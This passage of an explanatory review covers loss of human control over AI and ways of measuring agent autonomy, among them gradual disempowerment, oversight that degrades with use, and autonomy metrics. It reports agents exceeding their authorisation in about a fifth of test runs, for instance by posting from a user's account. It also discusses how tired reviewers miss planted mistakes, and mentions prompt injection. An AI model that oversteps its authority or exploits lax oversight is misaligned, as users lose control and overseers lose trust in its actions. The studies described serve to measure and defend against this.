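The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The main weakness was a lack of realism, since no study was a reliable guide to what systems do outside tests. Better evidence on the most dangerous properties may be hard to get. For example, it would be irresponsible to run a fully realistic test of whether a system can copy itself across the internet. The verdict on situational awareness depended on strict scoring of the studies, and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

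The 19 studies tested systems released up to mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The assessment also excludes passive loss and decisions that people deliberately delegate. Even strong evidence that no AI system wanted power would therefore not reassure the benefits office.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest account of passive loss across a whole society comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

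1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them this way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some harmful activities already bring profit or power, and AI systems may pursue these rewards more effectively than people do.
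5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, since wealth can buy political influence and political influence can protect wealth.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

People as a whole could lose influence step by step even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

In the economy, the loss of human control begins with wages. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because others earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want to buy. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to faster competitors. Expectations could also speed up the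 change, because a student who expects AI to replace translators may not train as one, leaving fewer people able to do the work.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that harms too many of its citizens risks losing revenue, and its police may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. If AI also ran the police and the army, they would be unlikely to refuse orders. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws.

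Culture also depends on people, because ideas spread only if people adopt them. If an idea is destructive enough, a community that adopts it may die out, and the idea may disappear too. AI systems could keep such an idea going without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023, as a small example of a pattern that spread partly through machines. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make a model from another company behave like it.

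The result could be *relative* or *absolute* disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today through investments or a universal basic income, but they would direct a shrinking share of a growing economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues' account differs from Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, although writers often group the two together. Her account ends in a collapse, whereas in theirs the economy could keep growing throughout.

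*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from losing influence over it. A city, for example, can depend completely on its water company and still regulate it. The paper also counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. By this standard, the benefits office has suffered a serious loss, but not a permanent one if it could retrain its staff within a few years.

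### Objections and replies

One objection is that economies, states and cultures correct each other. If companies stopped serving people, for example, governments could tax them and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between these systems can just as easily work against people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Redistribution would also make people dependent on the state just as the state needed them less.

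The same reply applies to *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also warns of gradual disempowerment and urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would pay for public services, but it would also make governments depend on AI for revenue.

The comparison with rentier states supports a weaker conclusion than either paper draws. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and that a state run by AI might not.

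Jedlička objects that people would resist. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but overlook feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, new political movements and changes in public attitudes. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which he thinks is inconsistent with history. But he warns that the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive, even before the most advanced systems arrive.

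This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. It is weaker against the claim that disempowerment could happen, because people may object to a change and still be unable to stop it. A shop owner who dislikes self-checkout machines may install them anyway if they allow the shop across the road to charge less.

People might also fail to object. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), cultural disempowerment is hard to recognise because people judge culture by preferences that culture itself has shaped. Someone whose tastes had gradually shifted towards what AI systems produce would notice that they liked different things, but wouldn't feel they had lost anything. But the same could be said of almost any cultural change, so to show that AI had reduced people's influence, a critic would need evidence other than their satisfaction, such as whether they could still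 find and support alternatives.

Others accept that people may lose relative power but deny that this would be bad. Replying to Kulveit's January 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power mostly to other people, so humanity as a whole lost none. Barnett's comparison works only if it doesn't matter whether humans or AI systems hold power, which is the point in dispute. It also gives little reassurance about absolute disempowerment.

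### Systems that do what people intend

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make a similar argument about individuals. They dispute the view, held by many researchers, that an AI system is safe if it does what people intend, because the system can influence those intentions.

An AI adviser that learns to make recommendations its user will approve of can succeed by finding better answers to difficult questions. It can also succeed, perhaps more easily, if the user comes to want simpler and more predictable things. The adviser needs no hidden goal for this to happen, and the user may feel in control throughout without being in control.

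Mitelut and colleagues propose that designers measure people's future options separately from their approval. They define a person's agency F at time t as the total value of the goals open to that person:

$$F_t=\sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

Here f(g) reflects both how much a goal would contribute to the person's well-being and whether the person could achieve it. A simple total could hide the loss of one option behind a gain in another, so they add a weight U for each goal when they judge an action a:

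$$K'(F_t,a)=\sum_i U_i(a)\,f(g_{i,t+1})$$

The weight is 1 if the action leaves the goal at least as valuable as before. Otherwise it is ζ, a penalty the designer chooses.

For example, a student could become a teacher or a musician, each worth 5 points. An adviser's recommendation raises teaching to 12 and lowers music to 2. The simple total rises from 10 to 14, so the advice looks helpful. If ζ is −2, the new score is 12 − 4 = 8, and the advice looks harmful.

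However, if the advice ended any chance of a career in music, the value of music would be zero, and zero multiplied by any penalty is still zero. The score would be 12, which makes destroying the option look better than damaging it. Penalizing the amount lost would avoid this flaw.

Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a truthful AI system advised simplified people without coercing them. When the system could affect their values, it changed those values drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. Whether real advisers have such large effects depends on how often people use them and how easily other experiences counteract the advice.

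They think people will be unable to judge how the actions of very capable systems affect their future options, so their proposed solution would increasingly rely on AI systems to make that judgement. The awkward consequence is that AI systems would then decide how much control people can safely hand over.

### How oversight weakens with use

One person supervising an AI system can lose control of it even if AI hasn't reshaped the economy or anyone's values. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the better an automatic system works, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

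People can gradually lose control of an agent in several ways. A user who sees one request for approval after another stops paying close attention. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Over the longer term, they may lose the skills to recognise a mistake, and beginners who rely on an agent may never acquire them.

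The clearest figures among the studies they cite come from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is consistent with doctors having come to rely on the AI, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of it.

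Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who used a search engine or no tool. This is much weaker evidence about oversight, because the participants were writing essays rather than checking an agent's work, and less brain activity is unsurprising during an easier task.

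The most direct evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of developers supervising coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers in the study treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often sensible, but they fail when supervision matters most, when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

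Bollinger and colleagues heard a similar account in interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security and digital investigation. As agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what they have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting loss of control requires watching how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. These are expert opinions, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

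Training may make the problem worse if a developer treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well and uses approvals to train the next version. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, the training will favour confident summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but do not report an experiment that demonstrates it.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a list to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep up with a plan in progress. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but users need time and attention to read them, and an explanation can be wrong. They recommend that staff take regular breaks, rotate between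 tasks, and practice working without AI. If they are right, a company that uses an agent will have to budget for continuing oversight as well as for the agent itself.

### A reviewer with eight hours

Oversight can also fail even when the reviewer is as skilled and attentive as before. Suppose the airline's refund agent sends every claim above 200 euros to a reviewer who works eight hours a day. With 200 claims a day, she has 144 seconds for each. After the airline buys a competitor, she receives 2,000 claims a day and has 14.4 seconds for each.

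The agent's settings and goal haven't changed. Its nominal level of autonomy hasn't either, because the reviewer still has to approve every claim. Anyone who counted human interventions would find ten times as many as before.

Suppose a proper check of a claim takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake if there is one, and the agent is wrong about 2% of claims. The reviewer can check 200 claims in six hours and 40 minutes, and she finds all four mistakes. With 2,000 claims, she has time to check only 240. If she picks these at random and approves the rest unread, she will find about five of the 40 mistakes.

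| Indicator | 200 claims a day | 2,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the reviewer | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average time for each | 144 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Claims she refuses | 4 (2%) | About 5 (0.24%) |
| Mistakes she approves | 0 | About 35 |
| Deliberate mistakes she catches, out of 20 | 20 | 2 or 3 |

The refusal rate is the most misleading of these figures. It falls by almost 90%, which would also happen if the agent had become much more accurate. A manager who saw only this number might conclude that the agent needed less supervision.

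Average review time gives a better warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether it falls while approvals stay constant, or fails to rise when the work becomes more complicated. But even with a short average review time, the reviewer might still catch most of the mistakes if she could tell at a glance which 240 claims were likely to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording whether reviewers look for more evidence when the stakes are higher, which here would mean checking whether she opens the flight records more often for the largest claims.

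Planting mistakes is the most direct test because the airline knows the right answers. If the agent has improved and the reviewer still has time to check everything, she will catch all 20, but if she is approving claims unread, she will miss most of them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

The airline could also have a second person recheck a random sample of approved claims, but the sample would have to be large enough to reliably include mistakes. In this example, 1.8% of approved claims are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes about one time in six. A sample of 300 would contain none about one time in 200.

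Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. If the airline punished short reviews, the reviewer could leave each claim open on her screen for longer.

The airline could restore the reviewer's control without changing the agent's level of autonomy by hiring nine more reviewers or by having a simple program compare each claim with the flight's arrival time. If the program could reliably settle 1,800 of the claims, she would again have 144 seconds for each of the others, though somebody would have to check the program.

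Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole societies, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. The decisions would be the hardest to count. A chief executive who signs whatever an AI system recommends would be recorded as the decision-maker, just as the reviewer appears to have decided 2,000 claims.

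## Measuring autonomy by inspecting code and running tests

An evaluator who distrusts records of human decisions can examine an agent before deployment by reading its code or giving it test tasks. Researchers have proposed several autonomy scores based on these methods. A score that measures operational autonomy should rise when someone turns off the requirement for human approval of the agent's actions, but not merely because a more skilled model does the same job under the same supervision.

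### Reading the program

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored the program that connects an agent's language model to its tools and determines when the agent consults a person. They read the program's code instead of running it, because running an unfamiliar agent can be expensive and may do damage. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

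They scored five attributes. The first two in the table determine an agent's *impact*, meaning what it can do, and the other three determine how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | The internet and the host machine |
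| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of exchanges between agents | A flexible sequence with a maximum length | No maximum |
| Human involvement | Always consults a person | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults a person |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Many of the scores come from a single setting. For example, AutoGen's parameter for human involvement has the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three columns.

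Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on joint verdicts. Eight of the ten could run any code, and seven never consulted a person. All of them kept at least some logs. Four of the applications show how much the profiles vary:

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human involvement | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG_Ollama | Middle | Lower | Lower | Lower | Middle |
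| Dream Team | Higher | Middle | Middle | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower | Middle |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Only the column for human involvement measures operational autonomy directly. Switching off approvals would raise GPT-Academic's score in that column from lower to higher, while giving it a better model would not change the score. The columns for actions and environment measure something closer to agency. Adding up the five scores, with one point for lower, two for middle and three for higher, would rank GPT-Academic as more autonomous than Dream Team, by 12 points to 11, even though GPT-Academic always consults a person and Dream Team never does. Cihon and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the attributes separately.

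The human-involvement score can be hard to assign. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, one sub-agent consults a person while the others work without one. Dream Team scored higher than GraphRAG_Ollama, perhaps because the person was only a fallback in Dream Team but the main source of input in GraphRAG_Ollama. Cihon and colleagues also wonder how to compare an agent that needs approval for every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several search tools. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three researchers reached 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in AutoGen's settings.

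An agent may also behave differently in use than its settings suggest. An AutoGen agent set to "always" will continue without its user if nobody answers in time and the developer has given it an automatic reply. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy first check but object that it can't show how an agent and its user interact.

The pilot found that most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which would be hard to learn any other way. Composio was an exception, since it consistently ran code outside the protective container. The people who choose a popular framework's defaults may therefore influence agents' autonomy more than the developers of any one product do.

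### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit, tests what AI models can do without help. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Cihon and colleagues list METR's tests among existing scales of autonomy, with levels ranging from tasks that take a few minutes to tasks that take a month.

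As a review on emptysqua.re explains, METR paid people to attempt a set of software tasks. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow people affect less, as the length of each task. It then gave the same tasks to the models with no time limit and fitted a curve to their successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

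Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. For example, if a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts success on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since the model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

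In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The best model at the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Taken at face value, this is a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower figure would mean hardly any progress. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the tests were almost too easy for the model and included few very long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take.

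METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot, presumably for recent models rather than the whole period since 2019. Performance was worse where the work required judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

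The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

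The curve is also based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

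Even a perfectly accurate horizon would measure only capability. Every model works alone throughout METR's tests, so human involvement never varies. A company could require a person to approve each command Opus 4.6 issues, and the model's horizon would still be 12 hours. The horizon helps a supervisor decide how much autonomy would be sensible, but it doesn't show how much the agent already has.

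### The hardest level an agent handles reliably

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to human time as a measure of difficulty because it also depends on who does the task. An accountant may finish a tax return in an hour that would take someone else a weekend. Wang and colleagues count steps instead. They condense the record of an agent's clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a title, and define a task's complexity as the number of these steps. They then define an agent's autonomy as the highest level of complexity k at which its success rate SR reaches a chosen threshold H:

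$$\text{Autonomy}=\max\{k \mid SR(k)\ge H\}$$

Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4. For a six-step job, Wang and colleagues would advise splitting the job into simpler ones.

The formula doesn't require the agent to pass the lower levels. An agent that managed only 50% of two-step tasks but 85% of four-step tasks would also get a 4. This could happen, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks that required finding information or coordinating with others. It would be safer to stop scoring at the first level the agent fails.

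To check the step counts, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases. A larger problem is that, in the 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) they used, most tasks outside computing, business and office work had no more than six steps. A low score in law, for instance, might mean only that nobody had written harder tests.

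Wang and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent can complete a task "without direct human intervention", but their formula doesn't count interventions. They also call the result a "capability boundary", which is more accurate. Like a time horizon, the result would be the same whether or not a human had to approve the agent's actions.

### Counting human help

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts interventions directly. It studies agents with a defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in an email or a web page. The defence labels data as trusted or untrusted and checks each consequential action against a security policy. A person has to approve any action that fails the check. Many ordinary agents need approval for every consequential action, so such a defence can save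 people work.

Let v be the number of actions in a task that need approval, and n the number of tasks. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load and the task completion rate with at most k interventions (TCR@k) are:

$$\text{HITL load}=\sum_{i\ \text{completed}}v_i\qquad \mathrm{TCR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i:\ i\ \text{completed and}\ v_i\le k\}\bigr|$$

Kolluri and colleagues leave unfinished tasks out of the load because they think a person would notice that the agent was making no progress and stop it.

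Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks. Agent A finishes eight, with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 interventions, so its load is 18. Agent B finishes six with no interventions, so its load is zero.

| Interventions allowed for each task | Agent A completes | Agent B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 or 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 60% |
| 6 or more | 80% | 60% |

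B is more autonomous by the operational definition because it finishes three times as many tasks without human involvement. A finishes more tasks when people are available to help, so an employer might still prefer it. If a person needs 30 minutes to do each task an agent leaves unfinished, A leaves an hour of work and B leaves two. A therefore saves time overall as long as each of the 18 human interventions in its work takes less than three minutes and 20 seconds.

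The load would be misleading without the completion rates. An agent that failed every task would have a load of zero, the same as B's. If B improved enough to finish a seventh task with four approvals, its load would rise from zero to four, although it could still do everything it did before.

The numbers also don't show whether people were approving A's actions or correcting its mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve every request, in which case the approvals don't change what the agent does. If all 18 interventions were approvals of this kind, A could have finished the same eight tasks with approvals switched off, and its unaided completion rate would rise from 20% to 80%. The 20% would then result from the security policy. But if people had been correcting A's mistakes, it might finish only two tasks without their help.

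Interventions can also differ in size. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can ask its user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On one benchmark, Prudentia's load was up to 1.9 times lower than that of an earlier secure agent. Not all of this reduction comes from endorsements, because Prudentia also plans its work to avoid unnecessary requests. When endorsements do reduce the load, the user makes fewer decisions, but each one permits more.

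Lassiter and Bent describe a simpler *human intervention rate*, the share of tasks in which somebody had to step in. Another version divides total interventions by total steps, so an agent could appear more autonomous just by taking smaller steps.

### Who creates the tasks

An agent that never asks for help may be carrying out a detailed list of instructions or working from a single sentence. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, try to capture this difference. They divide an agent's work into N tasks and count those that the agent created itself (N_I) and those on which it consulted someone (N_C). The initiative rate IR, consultation rate CR and combined autonomy score AS are:

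$$IR=\frac{N_I}{N}\qquad CR=\frac{N_C}{N}\qquad AS=w_1\,IR+w_2\,(1-CR)$$

The evaluator chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. Suppose a manager gives an agent two tasks, and the agent creates eight more and consults her about three of the ten. Its initiative rate is 0.8 and its consultation rate is 0.3, so with equal weights its autonomy score is 0.75. If it had split each of its own eight tasks in two and still consulted her about three, it would have scored 0.86 for the same work.

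The choice of weights can matter even more. With equal weights, an agent with an initiative rate of 0.9 that consults people on 60% of its tasks scores 0.65, the same as an agent with an initiative rate of 0.4 that consults them on 10%. An evaluator could put either agent ahead by changing the weights slightly.

A high initiative rate isn't evidence of intentional autonomy, since Trumpler and colleagues say that people keep ownership of the goal at every level.

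Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another without knowing future demand. Language-model agents played all four roles in 240 runs. In each run, one agent got one of five prompts based on Feng and colleagues' levels. The scores averaged 0.83 and few were low, even though in a fifth of the runs the prompt put the user in charge of all decisions. Prompting a model to be less autonomous apparently doesn't reliably make it so, and Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts gave them only limited control.

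Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically significant effect for the other two. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is "orthogonal" to, or independent of, capability. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they varied the prompt and not the model. The simulated user also approved every request, so consulting it could never have improved a decision.

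### The least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a person or another AI system is available to help an agent with a set of tasks. The helper does nothing in the first round, and an agent that reaches the required success rate is at level 5. If the agent falls short, the helper approves or rejects its actions in the second round, gives feedback and advice in the third, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent succeeds. The amount of help in the successful round determines the agent's level. Because this could take five rounds, evaluators may start at the level they expect and then try more or less help.

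The required success rate would decide how this test ranked agents A and B. At 60%, B would reach level 5 in the first round. A would pass with approvals, which would put it at level 4 if it needed no other help. At 80%, A would still be at level 4, but B would fail however much help it got, and the levels don't cover an agent like that. The helper's skill also matters, because an expert programmer might get a coding agent through a task with one remark, while a beginner might have to try several.

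The procedure finds the highest level at which an agent could work successfully, whatever its usual settings, so a certifier would still have to check the level at which the product runs. Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure but report no results from it.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent may also act more independently than its user has allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and expanded them into 286 test tasks, each with a list of actions that the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult an online forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. The software doesn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them.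 A simulated user answers the agent's questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one combination with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

Skill didn't seem to keep agents within their authority. Both of these models completed about 95% of the tasks, and across all 24 combinations of model, program and effort, completing tasks didn't correlate with exceeding authority. More reasoning made almost no difference either, with agents overstepping 19.3% of the time at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

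Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, program, reasoning effort and field of work. But the agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't show that making them ask more often would reduce overstepping.

The tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. It may also be too low for these tasks, since Zhang and colleagues looked only for the forbidden actions on their lists. The tasks were also short, with a limit of five minutes each.

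This rate shows how far an evaluator can rely on an agent's instructions to determine its autonomy. In situations like these, an evaluator who looked only at the instructions would be wrong about what the agent did in roughly one run in five. The rate doesn't measure autonomy itself, because an agent with permission to do anything could work alone for a week without exceeding its authority.

### Changing the settings, the model or the goal

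The table shows how three changes would affect each score. It assumes that the agent's approvals were permissions, not corrections, and that everything else stays the same.

| Score | Approvals switched off | More skilful model | Different assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection (human involvement) | Rises | No change | No change |
| Time horizon | No change | Rises | Depends on the kind of task |
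| Complexity threshold | No change | Rises | Depends on the kind of task |
| HITL load | Falls to zero | Can rise or fall | Can change |
| Completion without interventions | Rises | Usually rises | Can change |
| Combined autonomy score | Rises if the agent used to consult people | Unclear | Can change |
| Assisted evaluation | Little or no change | Rises | Can change |
| Rate of exceeding authority | Depends on what the user now permits | No clear effect | Can change |

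Time horizons and complexity thresholds measure capability. Assisted evaluation mostly does too, since it measures how much help an agent needs. Completion without interventions mixes capability with autonomy, because an agent can score badly by failing tasks or by asking for permission. Comparing completion rates across all levels of intervention helps separate the two. If an agent completes 20% of its tasks alone and 80% with unlimited approvals, its settings limit it, but if it completes 60% either way, its skill does.

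Code inspection is the only goal-invariant method in the table, because it scores settings. With the other methods, evaluators can make the comparison fair by giving every agent the same tasks, but the score still depends on the goal. For example, the agent that must ask before deleting files would have a much higher load on some tasks than on others, so its average would depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark included.

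These tests often use an assumed or simulated person in place of a real one. Kolluri and colleagues assume a person who approves everything, and Trumpler and colleagues programmed a simulated user to do the same. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user refuses any forbidden action that an agent proposes. None of these users gets tired, is ever unavailable, approves something by mistake or interrupts an agent that hasn't asked for help.

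## Measuring autonomy in agents at work

Companies that sell agents can also observe how customers use them, including when customers lose patience, change their minds or approve something by mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and the company's Claude models. It used "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It also treated autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product's design jointly produce.

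### Two sources of data

The first source was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the whole product, it can follow a session from the first request to the last and see when the user approves an action or interrupts. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

The second source was Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' programs call Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. Anthropic examined individual *tool calls*, which are actions such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, so it can't tell how these actions form longer tasks. It also can't see whether a customer's staff check the agent's work afterwards.

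### What the length of a turn measures

In Claude Code, a *turn* starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the decline was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

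A longer turn can mean that users trust the agent more, but it can also mean that the task is bigger or the agent is slower. For this reason, Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. One of its models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took all of a 45-minute turn, the same work would take 18 minutes in fast mode, with the same amount of human involvement. Splitting a job among several sub-agents also shortens the turn.

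A turn may still involve a human. Anthropic doesn't list a request for permission among the events that end a turn, so a long one could include several approvals and the time spent waiting for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

The 99.9th percentile also depends on who uses the product. In a million turns, it depends on the longest thousand, which a small group of enthusiasts could produce. Following the same users over time, on tasks of similar size, would show more clearly whether people were leaving the agent alone for longer.

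### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

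Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some programmers report similar preferences. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting coding agents' autonomy, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

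But experience may not have caused this change in behaviour. The approval data covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Others may always have wanted automatic approval but taken a while to change the setting.

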